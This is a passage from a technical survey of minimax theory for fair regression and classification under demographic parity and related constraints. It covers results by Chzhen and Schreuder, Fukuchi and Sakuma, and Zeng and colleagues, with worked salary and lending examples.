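| Sample size n | Parity imposed: R | Parity imposed: D | Plain least squares: R | Plain least squares: D |
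|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.96 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 5.04 |
| 3,000 | 4.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 4.10 |
| 30,000 | 4.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.01 |

The fair predictor's two scores differ by 4, which is U(f*). This gap is the same for every fair predictor because the groups differ only by a shift. When the groups also differ in spread, the gap can vary from one fair predictor to another.

The company can use D to work out how much data it needs to learn the best fair rule, but D does not measure that rule's own risk. If the gap between the groups were 20 thousand instead of 4 thousand, U(f*) would be 100. At n = 3,000, the fair predictor would then have a risk of 100.09, and D would still be 0.09.

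A small D also guarantees a small unfairness. Replacing each prediction f(x, s) with f0*(x, s) moves every group's distribution onto the barycenter of f*, at a total cost of D(f). The unfairness of f is the smallest cost of moving the groups onto any common distribution, so

U(f) ≤ D(f)

A predictor with D = 0.09 therefore has an unfairness of at most 0.09. With two equally large groups, the W2 distance between the distributions of their predictions is then at most 0.6 thousand.

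### Fairness consistency

Fukuchi and Sakuma require a method to become fair as the sample grows, at a stated speed. Let V(f) be the largest W2 distance between the predictions for any two groups. They call a method consistently fair, with exponent r and failure probability δ, if there are constants C and n₀ such that

P( V(f̂) > C · n^(−r) ) ≤ δ for all n ≥ n₀

With r = 1/2, the permitted distance halves whenever the sample quadruples. C can be any constant, so the definition sets no limit on unfairness at a particular sample size. It is therefore much weaker than Chzhen and Schreuder's validity condition, which a method must meet at the sample size the company has.

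For exponents up to 1/2, the best achievable error in Fukuchi and Sakuma's model depends on neither r nor δ, because U ≤ D. The best methods have an expected D of order 1/n, so with high probability the squared distances between groups are also of order 1/n, and the distances themselves are of order 1/√n. Any method that learns f0* at the best rate is therefore already consistently fair. Fairness changes the target from f* to f0*, but requiring the method to be fair doesn't make the problem any harder. They leave exponents above 1/2 open.

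### Slopes and feature means that vary by group

In the offset model, groups differ only in a constant. Fukuchi and Sakuma let the coefficients and the average features differ as well:

Y = ⟨X, β_S*⟩ + ξ

There are d features and M groups. In group s, the features are normal with mean μ_s. They are uncorrelated and have the same variance σ_X² in every group. The noise ξ is normal with variance σ².

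The model covers direct discrimination, where the coefficients differ because women earn less per hour than men, and indirect discrimination, where the feature means differ because women work fewer paid hours. It has no separate offset, so it cannot exactly represent a difference in base salary and does not contain the offset model as a special case.

Within group s, the optimal predictions are normal. Their standard deviation is σ_X·‖β_s*‖, where ‖β_s*‖ is the length of the coefficient vector (the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients). Averaging the groups' quantile functions gives

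f0*(x, s) = L̄ · ⟨β_s*/‖β_s*‖, x − μ_s⟩ + Σ_{s'} w_{s'} · ⟨β_{s'}*, μ_{s'}⟩

where L̄ is the weighted average of the lengths and the weights are population shares. The fair optimum subtracts the group's average features, rescales the coefficients to the common length L̄ and adds the overall average prediction.

Suppose the features are schooling and experience, both with a standard deviation of 1. The coefficients, in thousands, are (1.8, 2.4) in group A and (4, 3) in group B, so the vectors have lengths 3 and 5. If the average predictions are 30 and 34, this is the earlier example with unequal spreads, and U(f*) is 5. With equal weights, the fair optimum rescales both vectors to length 4, giving (2.4, 3.2) in group A and (3.2, 2.4) in group B. Both groups' predictions then have mean 32 and standard deviation 4.

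The fair coefficients still differ between the groups. For a person with average experience for their group and one unit more schooling than their group's average, the prediction is 34.4 thousand in A and 35.2 thousand in B. Demographic parity constrains the distribution of predictions but does not fix the weight of each feature.

### Why spread makes fair learning harder

Fukuchi and Sakuma prove that the minimax value of D is of order

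σ² · B² · dM / n

as long as the features' variance and means are not too large. dM is the number of unknown coefficients, and without B² this would be the ordinary rate for fitting a separate regression in each group. B measures how much the lengths of the coefficient vectors differ, and it has no counterpart in ordinary regression.

To see where B comes from, consider what f0* does to each group's coefficients. It multiplies them by L̄/‖β_s*‖, and a method that imitates f0* multiplies its estimation errors by about the same factor. In a group whose predictions vary little, the factor is large. The average squared factor is

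(1/M) · Σ_s ( L̄ / ‖β_s*‖ )²

and B² is an upper limit on this average over the class of distributions. For two equally large groups with an average length of 4, it takes these values:

| Lengths in A and B | Factor in A | Factor in B | Average squared factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 and 5 | 1.33 | 0.80 | 1.21 |
| 2 and 6 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 2.22 |
| 1 and 7 | 4.00 | 0.57 | 8.16 |

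With ten features, σ² = 25 and n = 1,000, the ordinary rate σ²dM/n is 0.5. Moderate differences in spread raise it to about 0.6, and lengths of 1 and 7 raise it to about 4.1. If the features predict nothing in one group, that group's length is zero and the factor is infinite. Everyone in the group then has the same optimal prediction, and the theory excludes such ties.

Group sizes matter too, because L̄ is a weighted average. The average squared factor is 11 if a 90% majority has length 5 and the minority has length 1, but 1.02 if the lengths are swapped. Fair learning is therefore hardest when the features carry little information about a small minority, because the method must stretch that group's predictions to match the spread of the majority's.

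B depends on the units as well as on these differences, because Fukuchi and Sakuma require it to be at least as large as the length of the longest coefficient vector. If both groups' coefficient vectors have length 4, B is at least 4, although the average squared factor is only 1. The rate describes the worst distribution in the class and overstates the difficulty for a company whose groups have similar spreads.

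### Why differences in averages matter less

Correcting a difference in averages requires estimating only one number per group, the average prediction, and this doesn't get harder as the number of features grows. Correcting the spread while keeping the right ranking requires estimating the direction of the whole coefficient vector, which has d components.

The upper bound in the theorem reflects this difference. Apart from terms that vanish faster than 1/n, the bounds are

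lower: c · B² · σ²dM / n

upper: C · B² · max{ σ²dM , σ_X²M , m² } / n

where c and C are constants and m is the largest permitted length of a group's mean feature vector. The feature means appear only in the upper bound. With ten features, two groups and σ² = 25, σ²dM is 500. If the features have a standard deviation of 1, m would have to exceed 22 before it affected the maximum. With raw features, such as 150 hours of work a month, m² is far larger than 500 and the bounds no longer match.

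Fukuchi and Sakuma suggest that indirect discrimination may be removable without increasing the error, but call the evidence inconclusive. The lower bound is especially weak evidence because its proof considers only distributions in which every feature mean is zero, so it would not reflect any difficulty caused by the means.

Their estimator shows more directly why averages are the easier part. It splits each group's data into thirds and estimates the length of the coefficient vector from the first, its direction from the second and the feature means from the third. It rescales every estimated direction to the same length, so the predictions have exactly the same spread in every group, even if the directions are wrong. The only remaining unfairness comes from errors in the estimated feature means and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

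As in the offset model, the proven constants are too large to guide a choice of sample size. The bound on the squared error of an estimated direction is

84e¹⁰ · σ²d / ( σ_X² · ‖β_s*‖² · n )

where n is the number of people used to estimate it. Two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so the bound is useless until it falls below 4. With ten features, σ² = 25, σ_X = 1 and a length of 4, that takes more than 7 million people. The actual error is about 0.014 with 1,000 people.

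### Features whose correlations differ by group

The equal spread of these predictions depends on the features being uncorrelated and equally variable in every group, which is rarely true of real data. *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (Tierny, Charpentier and Hu, 2025) drops this assumption. In its model, each group has its own feature mean μ_s and covariance matrix Σ_s. The coefficients β are the same in every group, and the group label adds a term γS to the outcome. The model is therefore broader than Fukuchi and Sakuma's in allowing any covariance within each group, but narrower in requiring the groups to share coefficients.

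The best partially fair predictor again mixes f* with f0*. It converts each prediction into a number of standard deviations from the group's average, using the group's own covariance matrix, and then applies a new average and standard deviation. The main contribution is a formula that splits the unfairness of a linear predictor by its source:

U(f) = γ²·Var(S) + Var(⟨μ_S, β⟩) + 2γ·Cov(S, ⟨μ_S, β⟩) + Var( √(βᵀΣ_Sβ) )

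The first term comes from using the group label, and the second from differences in average features. The third is the interaction of these two, and the fourth, which the paper calls structural, comes from differences in how much the predictions vary. The table applies the formula to two companies. In each, the two groups are the same size, the average gap is 4 thousand, and the standard deviations are 3 thousand and 5 thousand. In the first company, the label contributes 3 thousand to the gap and the features contribute 1 thousand. In the second company, the label contributes 6 thousand and the features reduce the gap by 2 thousand.

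| Source of unfairness | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Group label | 2.25 | 9 |
| Average features | 0.25 | 1 |
| Interaction | 1.50 | −6 |
| Spread of predictions | 1.00 | 1 |
| Total | 5.00 | 5 |

The total is the same in both companies, but dropping the label's contribution leaves group B ahead by 1 thousand in the first and behind by 2 thousand in the second. The interaction term belongs to neither source alone, so the formula does not give a clean percentage of "direct" bias.

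Tierny and colleagues compare the three linear corrections on the crime data, on law school data and on records of more than 130,000 intensive care patients, for whom the task is to predict a blood pressure reading. They measure unfairness by the largest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between groups and average over 50 runs. Each cell gives this distance, followed by the root mean squared error:

| Method | Crime | Law school | Intensive care |
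|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.61; 0.15 | 0.43; 0.37 | 0.15; 10.3 |
| Chzhen and Schreuder's offset correction | 0.54; 0.15 | 0.08; 0.37 | 0.14; 10.3 |
| Fukuchi and Sakuma | 0.20; 0.19 | 0.15; 0.39 | 0.13; 12.5 |
| Tierny and colleagues | 0.12; 0.19 | 0.07; 0.37 | 0.03; 10.4 |

On the law school data, equalizing the offsets is enough, and the difference between 0.08 and 0.07 is within the variation between runs. On the intensive care data, only the new correction brings the distance close to zero, with almost no loss of accuracy. On the crime data, the new correction raises the squared error by about 60%.

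The comparison probably understates what the offset correction can do. Tierny and colleagues compute it from the raw features, whereas Chzhen and Schreuder centred the crime data first, which removes the second source of unfairness as well as the first.

### Exact parity for any predictor

The linear formulas assume normally distributed features. Chzhen and Schreuder also give a post-processing procedure that works with any trained predictor, including a random forest. It needs the features and groups of an additional sample of people, but not their outcomes.

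The procedure splits the additional sample in half within each group and adds a tiny random number to every prediction to break ties. It uses the first half to rank a new person within their group. If this half contains N members of the group, and j of them have lower predictions than the new person, the rank is

(j + u) / (N + 1)

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. With N = 4 and j = 2, for example, the rank falls somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The second half supplies an estimated quantile function for each group. The new prediction is the weighted average of these functions at the person's rank, as in the formula for f0*.

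This achieves exact demographic parity for every predictor, every distribution and every sample size. The new person and the N others are independent draws from the same group, so j is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to N. The number u spreads the rank evenly between these steps, which makes the rank exactly uniform between 0 and 1 in every group. Everyone's rank then goes through the same function, which comes from the other half of the data, so the final predictions have the same distribution in every group. Chzhen and Schreuder took the idea from conformal prediction, a method for building prediction intervals that are valid without assumptions about the distribution.

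The guarantee seems to contradict Fukuchi and Sakuma's remark that only a constant predictor can ensure exact parity when the distribution is unknown, but the two differ in what they count as random. Chzhen and Schreuder's parity holds over all the randomness in the procedure, including the draw of the additional sample. A company that draws that sample once and uses it for everybody is therefore not guaranteed exact parity.

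Suppose the first half contains 99 members of each group. On average over samples, exactly 50% of each group receives a rank below 0.5. This share varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the difference between two groups has a standard deviation of 7 points. With 9,999 members of each group, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.7 points. Applicants who face the finished system experience this difference, and the theorem does not limit it.

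### What the accuracy guarantee needs

Exact parity alone is easy to achieve, since constant predictions have it too. Chzhen and Schreuder therefore also bound the distance from f0*. If f is the original predictor and the additional sample contains 2N_s people from group s, the average absolute distance between the post-processed predictor and f0* is at most a constant times

E|f − f*| + Σ w_s/√N_s + size of the added noise

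The first term is the average absolute error of the original predictor, and the second is the error from estimating ranks and quantiles. If groups appear in the sample in proportion to their weights, the second term is at most of order √(M/N), where N is the sum of the N_s.

This bound, unlike the parity guarantee, needs an assumption about the distribution. Within each group, the optimal predictions must fill an interval, and their density must stay between two positive constants. The upper limit is mild, but the lower limit excludes every distribution with thin tails, including the normal distribution, so the bound does not cover Chzhen and Schreuder's own linear model.

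Quantiles are hard to estimate where few people's predictions fall. If predictions are normal with a standard deviation of 4 thousand, the median of a sample of 1,000 has a standard error of about 0.16 thousand. The standard error rises to about 0.47 thousand at the 99th percentile and about 1.2 thousand at the 99.9th. Chzhen and Schreuder expect that a weaker smoothness condition on the quantile function would be enough.

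The guarantee is also weaker for squared error. The bound on the root mean squared distance from f0* depends on either the largest error of the original predictor or the square root of its average absolute error. In the second case, reducing the average absolute error to a quarter only halves this part of the bound.

### The crime data

Chzhen and Schreuder compared this post-processing step with their linear method on the Communities and Crime data. In each of 100 random splits, they trained the original predictors on 50% of the communities, used another 30%, without their outcomes, for post-processing, and tested on the remaining 20%. They weighted all groups equally.

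The random forest did best at every level of unfairness. It went through the same post-processing as the nearest-neighbour predictor, so its lead over that predictor comes from better original predictions.

The groups' distributions matched almost perfectly on the 30% used for post-processing and less closely on the test communities, as one would expect from a guarantee that averages over samples. The 30% was about 600 communities, of which only about 300 were available for computing ranks. If the two groups were equally large, the share of a group below a rank of 0.5 would vary by about 4 percentage points from sample to sample.

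### From ordinary regression to fair regression

The experiment suggests that a better ordinary predictor leads to a better fair one. Fukuchi proves a general version of this for the squared distance D. Each group has a transport map, the increasing function that turns a person's optimal prediction into their fair prediction. In the salary example, group A's map adds 2 thousand and group B's subtracts 2 thousand. The best fair predictor applies f* and then the group's map, so a method can learn the two separately.

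Let e(n) be the minimax risk of ordinary regression within one group, from n observations. Fukuchi's theorem states that the minimax value of D satisfies

e(n) ≤ minimax D ≤ C · [ L² · Σ w_s · e(n_s) + ( ñ / ln ñ )^(−a/(a+b)) ]

n_s is the number of observations from group s, and n is their total. The number ñ is the smallest value of n_s/w_s, which equals n when the sample shares match the weights. If a group makes up 10% of a sample of 1,000 but has a weight of one half, ñ is only 200. The first term in the brackets is the error of ordinary regression and the second is the error of estimating the transport maps.

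A map can stretch or shrink the difference between any two predictions in a group by at most a factor of L. For groups with standard deviations of 3 and 5, the maps multiply differences by 4/3 and 4/5, so L = 4/3 is enough. With standard deviations of 1 and 7, L must be at least 4. Stretching predictions also stretches their errors, which is why L² multiplies the first term. Fukuchi and Sakuma's B² arises for the same reason in the linear model.

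The exponents a and b describe how complicated the maps can be. Fukuchi approximates the maps by a sequence of increasingly rich families of functions. At step j, the approximation error is at most of order 2^(−aj), while the logarithm of the family's size grows like 2^(bj). A richer family fits the true maps better but has a larger estimation error, of order 2^(bj)·ln(n)/n. The two errors balance when 2^j is about (n/ln n)^(1/(a+b)), which gives the second term of the bound.

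If the maps have γ derivatives, in a suitable average sense, then a = 2γ and b = 1, and the error is of order n^(−2γ/(2γ+1)) up to logarithmic factors. If a fixed number of parameters describes the maps, as with shifts and rescalings, then b = 0 and the error is of order ln(n)/n.

### What the theorem assumes

Three conditions concern the class of distributions as a whole. First, any permitted distribution of the features can occur with any permitted distribution of the outcomes. Second, swapping the groups' distributions gives another member of the class, so the learner has no prior knowledge of how the groups differ. Third, the average of two possible optimal predictors for a group is also a possible optimal predictor for that group.

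The lower bound uses a distribution in which all groups are identical. This case involves no unfairness, because f* already satisfies parity and so equals f0*. The weighted average of a fair method's group predictors is then an estimate of f*, and by the third condition it belongs to the set of permitted predictors. Its worst-case error therefore can't be smaller than that of the best ordinary method.

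Two more conditions concern the distribution of optimal predictions within each group. It must have a density, which again rules out ties. It must also satisfy a Poincaré-type inequality, meaning that the variance of any smooth function g of the predictions is at most a constant times the average of its squared slope. This excludes distributions that consist of separate clusters. If half of a group has predictions near 20 thousand and half near 40 thousand, with nobody in between, g can be flat on each cluster but take different values on the two. Its variance is then positive while its average squared slope is zero, which violates the inequality. Normal distributions satisfy the inequality, but the theorem does not literally cover the Gaussian models above because it also requires outcomes to lie in a bounded range.

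### When fairness adds nothing to the rate

Fairness leaves the rate unchanged when ordinary regression is at least as hard as estimating the maps. This is common because a transport map is a function of a single number, the prediction, while f* usually depends on many features. If f* has β derivatives and depends on t features, the ordinary minimax risk is of order n^(−2β/(2β+t)). (Fukuchi's own example omits the factor of 2 in the numerator, which does not affect the conclusion.) Suppose that f* and the maps both have two derivatives. At n = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the two terms are:

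| Features that f* depends on | Ordinary regression | Transport maps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.0022 | 0.0006 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.0006 |
| 10 | 0.072 | 0.0006 |

With five features, the maps add about 4% to the error of ordinary regression. Fukuchi points to images, text and audio as cases where the regression term dominates, and concludes that practitioners can focus on improving ordinary predictors. If f* first combines the features into a few intermediate quantities, the rate depends on how many inputs each step uses, which can be smaller than the total number of features.

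The risk of linear regression falls as 1/n, faster than the error for smooth maps in general, so the upper bound exceeds the lower one. The bounds agree up to a logarithmic factor only if the maps also have a fixed number of parameters. The theorem also treats the number of groups as fixed. With ten equally large groups and an ordinary risk proportional to 1/n, each group has only a tenth of the data, so the regression term is ten times the lower bound, even ignoring constants.

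"Adds nothing" refers only to learning f0*, which still has a risk of 4 in the salary company.

Fukuchi's method trains an ordinary predictor on half of the data and estimates the maps from its predictions on the other half. For every fair value z, the weighted average of the optimal predictions that the maps send to z must equal z. For example, a fair salary of 39 thousand corresponds to 37 thousand in group A and 41 thousand in group B, which average to 39 thousand. Searching over maps that satisfy this condition may be computationally difficult. An earlier method replaces the condition with a penalty, but Fukuchi's error rate does not cover that method.

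Fukuchi also presents the result as faster than the bound in the 2020 paper by Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, which cannot fall faster than 1/√n, but that bound is for the average absolute distance and Fukuchi's is for the squared distance. Chzhen and Schreuder's rank-based procedure can be compared on the same scale. Its sampling term for the root mean squared distance is of order 1/√N, or 1/N after squaring, which is smaller than n^(−2γ/(2γ+1)) for any γ. Fukuchi's theorem has two advantages over theirs. It permits densities that approach zero, and the squared error of the original predictor enters the bound directly, without the loss in Chzhen and Schreuder's version.

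## The minimax cost of fairness in classification

A lender that only approves or refuses loans has to put each applicant on the correct side of a cut-off, which does not require an accurate estimate of every applicant's probability of repayment. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) studies how well any method can learn such decisions from a limited sample when two groups must have similar approval rates. As in regression, part of the loss of accuracy remains even with unlimited data. The method must also estimate each group's cut-off from the sample, which in some cases takes more data than estimating the repayment probabilities.

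### A different threshold for each group

Let η_s(x) be the probability that an applicant from group s with features x repays. For a classifier f, R(f) is now the share of wrong decisions, meaning loans to people who default and refusals of people who would have repaid. Without a fairness requirement, the most accurate rule accepts everyone whose probability of repaying is above ½.

Demographic disparity is the difference in acceptance rates:

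DD(f) = P( accept | B ) − P( accept | A )

The lender chooses a limit δ and requires DD(f) to lie between −δ and δ. With δ = 0.1, the two rates may differ by at most 10 percentage points. δ is an absolute limit, unlike α, which is relative to the unfairness of f*.

Suppose the groups are equally large, and repayment probabilities range evenly from 0 to 0.8 in group A and from 0.2 to 1 in group B. With a threshold of ½ for everyone, the lender accepts 37.5% of A and 62.5% of B, and 28.75% of its decisions are wrong. To narrow the difference in acceptance rates, it has to accept more people from A or fewer from B. It adds the fewest mistakes by changing its decisions about people whose probabilities are closest to ½. For example, accepting someone from A with a probability of 0.48 instead of refusing them raises the chance of a mistake by only 0.04, from 0.48 to 0.52.

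The best δ-fair classifier therefore moves both thresholds away from ½:

accept in A if η_A(x) > ½ − t/(2w_A)

accept in B if η_B(x) > ½ + t/(2w_B)

Here w_A and w_B are the groups' population shares, and t is the smallest non-negative number that reduces the disparity to δ. Under this formula, the last change in either group adds the same number of expected mistakes per unit of disparity removed. Accepting a further share h of group A reduces the disparity by h and affects a share w_A·h of the population. At A's threshold, each of these decisions adds t/w_A expected mistakes, so the total is t·h. The same calculation for B gives t·h.

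In the example, the thresholds are ½ − t and ½ + t:

| Limit δ | t | Threshold in A | Threshold in B | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 28.75% |
| 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 42.5% | 57.5% | 28.95% |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 47.5% | 52.5% | 29.55% |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 50% | 50% | 30.00% |

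The number t is the rate at which error rises as the limit on disparity tightens. At δ = 0.05, reducing the permitted disparity by another percentage point adds about 0.08 points of error. This rate starts at zero and then grows, so early reductions add little error here too. Halving the disparity to 12.5 points would add 0.31 points of error, a quarter of the 1.25 points that full parity adds.

Parity moves the smaller group's threshold further. If 90% of applicants belong to B and 10% to A, parity requires thresholds of 0.32 in A and 0.52 in B, and the lender then accepts 60% of each group. The error rises by 0.45 percentage points overall, but by about 4 points in A and 0.05 points in B. As in regression with population weights, nearly all of the loss of accuracy falls on the minority.

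These rules need the group label, so the legal limits on its use apply here too. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives optimal classifiers for a wider family of fairness measures, including differences in true positive or false positive rates.

### When the limit costs nothing

If the unconstrained rule already has a disparity of at most δ, the limit changes nothing and t is 0. Otherwise, t is normally positive, and the lender has to give up some accuracy.

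Ties, meaning applicants whose repayment probability is exactly ½, create an exception. Suppose half of group A has a repayment probability above ½, while in group B 45% are above ½ and 10% are at exactly ½. Group B's acceptance rate is 55% if the lender accepts all the tied applicants and 45% if it refuses them all. Either decision about a tied applicant is wrong half of the time, so the lender can accept half of them by lottery and reach parity without raising its expected error rate. Here t is again 0, but the limit determines how the lender must treat the ties.

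### Why ordinary excess risk can be negative

Excess risk is normally the error of a learned classifier minus that of the best one. Under a fairness limit, the best permitted classifier is not the most accurate one, so a method could do well on this measure simply by breaking the limit. In the lender's example with δ = 0, the common threshold of ½ has an error of 28.75% and the best permitted classifier has an error of 30%, so the threshold's excess risk is −1.25 points.

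Zeng and colleagues add a charge for disparity. If f_δ is the best δ-fair classifier, and group B is the one with the higher acceptance rate, then

fairness-aware excess risk = R(f) − R(f_δ) + t·( DD(f) − δ )

The common threshold now scores −0.0125 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0125. No classifier can score below zero, because f_δ minimises R(f) + t·DD(f) over all classifiers, fair or not. The score is the sum of the decisions on which f and f_δ differ, each weighted by twice the distance between the applicant's probability and the correct threshold for their group, so mistakes about people close to the threshold add little.

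Because of this penalty, Zeng and colleagues do not need a condition like Chzhen and Schreuder's validity condition, and their lower bound applies to every classifier. A classifier with a small score can still exceed δ, particularly when t is small.

The charge is also negative for a classifier that is fairer than necessary. Suppose the limit is 0.15 and the lender imposes full parity anyway. The classifier's error is 1.05 points higher than it needs to be, but the charge subtracts 0.04 × 0.15, or 0.6 points, which leaves a score of 0.45 points. Calculating the ordinary loss of accuracy therefore requires the disparity as well as the score.

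### The lower bound

The difficulty of the problem depends on three numbers. The dimension d is the number of features. The smoothness β describes how gradually the repayment probability changes with the features. When β = 1, the probability changes at most in proportion to the change in the features, and a larger β means a smoother function. The margin γ describes how few people are close to their group's threshold. The share of people whose probability is within ε of the threshold is at most of order ε^γ. In the lender's example, this share is proportional to ε, so γ = 1. If it were proportional to ε^4, γ would be 4, and halving ε would reduce the share to a sixteenth.

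For every method, the class contains a distribution on which the expected fairness-aware excess risk is at least of the order of the larger of

n^(−β(1+γ)/(2β+d)) for learning the probabilities

n^(−(1+γ)/(2γ)) for learning the thresholds

The probability term is the same as in classification without a fairness limit. With n examples, an estimate of η_s(x) has an error e of order n^(−β/(2β+d)). This error leads to a wrong decision only for people whose η_s(x) is within about e of the threshold. They make up a share of order e^γ, and each adds at most about 2e to the score, so the total is of order e^(1+γ).

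The threshold term comes from the fairness limit. Even a lender that knew every applicant's repayment probability exactly would have to find the thresholds at which the acceptance rates differ by δ. A sample determines acceptance rates only to within about 1/√n. Moving a threshold by a distance m changes the acceptance rate by about m^γ, so two thresholds that far apart can be distinguished only if m^γ is larger than 1/√n. The threshold is therefore uncertain by about n^(−1/(2γ)), and raising this to the power 1 + γ gives the second rate. If the unconstrained rule already meets the limit by a clear margin, the correct threshold is ½ in both groups and does not have to be estimated.

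### When fairness slows learning

A large margin makes ordinary classification easier, because few people are close enough to the threshold for a small error to matter. It makes the thresholds harder to find, because moving them changes hardly any decisions. With d = 4, β = 1 and n = 10,000, and with all constants set to 1, the two terms are:

| Margin γ | Learning the probabilities | Learning the thresholds |
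|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.046 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 0.0022 | 0.0022 |
| 4 | 0.0005 | 0.0032 |

Fairness slows the rate only if γ is above 1 + d/(2β), which is 3 here. At γ = 4, it slows the rate from n^(−0.83) to n^(−0.63), so halving the error takes about 3 times as much data instead of 2.3 times.

Few realistic problems are likely to have such a margin. If the repayment probability rises steadily through the threshold as income rises, the share of people within ε of the threshold is proportional to ε, and γ is 1. The theorem also requires γβ to be at most d. To see why when β = 1, consider an applicant exactly at the threshold. Everyone whose features are within a small distance r of the applicant's has a repayment probability that differs from the threshold by at most a constant multiple of r. If the features are spread over all d dimensions, these people make up a share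 of order r^d, so γ cannot exceed d.

With four features and β = 1, fairness therefore slows the rate only for γ between 3 and 4. At γ = 4, the probability touches the threshold only at isolated combinations of features, like the tip of a cone. With two features, no value of γ is both large enough to slow the rate and small enough for the theorem to apply. The result mostly agrees with Fukuchi's for regression, in that a fair rule can usually be learned at the same rate as an ordinary one.

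One of the paper's conditions contains an apparent misprint. Zeng and colleagues also assume a minimum share of people near the threshold, since otherwise the acceptance rates would carry no information about its position. They print this minimum as a multiple of ε^(1/γ) and the maximum as a multiple of ε^γ. For γ above 1, the minimum exceeds the maximum once ε is small enough, so no distribution satisfies both. At γ = 4 and ε = 0.1, the two powers are 0.56 and 0.0001. Using the exponent γ in both places removes the conflict and fits the threshold rate and the supporting lemma. As of June 2025, the submission history lists only the original version of March 2024.

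### FairBayes-DDP+

Zeng and colleagues also construct a method, FairBayes-DDP+, that attains the lower bound. It estimates the repayment probabilities and applies a separate threshold to each group, with an offset. Adjusting δ changes only the thresholds, so the probabilities do not need to be estimated again. In the experiments, the method kept disparity at the chosen level, ran faster than several competing methods and had a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

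One test uses the Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Average accuracy was 0.791 at δ = 0 and 0.808 at δ = 0.14. (The caption of the results gives 1,000 repetitions, but the text gives 50.) Accuracy was therefore 1.7 percentage points lower under exact parity than with a permitted disparity of 14 points. The ratio, about 0.12 points of accuracy per point of disparity, estimates the average value of t over this range.

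The loss is larger relative to the accuracy that the features add. Only about a quarter of the people in Adult earn more than $50,000, so predicting "no" for everyone is right about 76% of the time, and it satisfies parity exactly. The classifier with δ = 0.14 improves on this by about 5 points, and requiring exact parity removes roughly a third of that improvement.

### Features that are whole curves

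*Fairness-aware Bayes optimal functional classification* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to features that form a curve, such as a record of physical activity. Its method, Fair-FLDA, assumes that the curves are Gaussian. It uses one part of the data to estimate how much more likely each curve is under one outcome than under the other, and another part to set the group thresholds.

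They prove upper bounds for this method but no matching minimax lower bound. One bound shows that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the disparity exceeds δ by at most a constant times √(ln(1/ε)/n), where n is the number of people in the part of the data used for the thresholds. This holds for demographic disparity and for differences in true positive rates or false positive rates.

Another bound covers the fairness-aware excess risk. For differences in true positive rates, the part due to fairness is of order 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor, and the error from estimating the curves is larger. How fast that error falls depends on how the difference between the two outcomes' average curves is distributed over the components. Suppose the variance of the j-th component falls as j^(−2). If the difference between the average curves falls as j^(−4), the bound is of order N^(−5/6), where N is the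 sample size. If the difference falls only as j^(−2), the bound is of order N^(−1/6), and halving it requires 64 times as much data. In the main simulations the difference falls as j^(−1.5), the boundary rate at which the theorem no longer applies.

Hu and colleagues also bound the ordinary difference in error from the best δ-fair classifier. This bound has an extra term of order t/√N, because the learned disparity may differ from δ by about 1/√N and each unit of disparity trades against t units of accuracy. The threshold term in Zeng and colleagues' lower bound always shrinks faster than 1/√n. A method can therefore be optimal by the fairness-aware score while its actual error approaches that of the best δ-fair classifier more slowly.

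A lender that wants to stay below δ with high probability can aim for a lower disparity. For 95% confidence, Hu and colleagues subtract a correction of √(2 ln(20)/n) from δ, where n is the number of training examples. The correction is 0.077 with 1,000 examples and 0.035 with 5,000. If δ is smaller than the correction, the method imposes full parity. In the simulations, the uncorrected method met the limit in the median run but slightly exceeded it in some others, while the corrected version kept the disparity below δ in at least 95% of runs.

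On real activity records from 3,252 Americans, the task was to distinguish people under 20 from people over 50 while treating Black and White participants similarly. The correction was less reliable on these data. The 95th percentile of the disparity in true positive rates across runs was still slightly above δ, although both versions were about as accurate as the unconstrained classifier.

Curves can contain enough information for a classifier to make almost no mistakes. Differences in true and false positive rates then vanish without any correction, but demographic disparity remains. In the simulations, 40% of one group and 70% of the other have a positive outcome, so a perfect classifier has a demographic disparity of 30 percentage points.

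### Equal error rates

In the lender's example, the best rule that satisfies equalized odds (equal true and false positive rates) has thresholds of about 0.43 in group A and 0.57 in group B. In each group, it accepts 71% of those who would repay and 29% of those who would not. The error is 29.3%, 0.56 percentage points above the unconstrained minimum. This increase is less than half of the increase under demographic parity.

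*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a lower bound on the error of any such decision when the groups' repayment rates p_A and p_B differ:

error ≥ min(p, 1 − p) · ( 1 − G / |p_A − p_B| )

where p is the overall repayment rate and G is the difference in acceptance rates. The reason is that, with equal error rates, G equals |p_A − p_B| times the distance between the true and false positive rates. A small G therefore means that the decision barely separates people who repay from people who do not. In the example, p_A is 0.4, p_B is 0.6 and G is 0.083, and the bound equals the actual error of 29.3%. If the lender insists on demographic parity as well, G is 0 and the bound rises to 50%, which is no better than refusing everyone.

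This bound holds for every distribution and does not depend on sample size, like the population trade-offs that Menon and Williamson derived in 2018. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026) give a minimax result for limited data in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*. Their result concerns equal opportunity, the part of equalized odds that compares true positive rates.

They note that a classifier trained on few positive examples from one group may miss more of that group's positives. To correct this, they add artificial examples until all four combinations of group and outcome are equally common. The target is the classifier one would obtain from unlimited data balanced this way. Its true positive rates may still differ between the groups, because balancing changes the number of examples in each combination but not their features.

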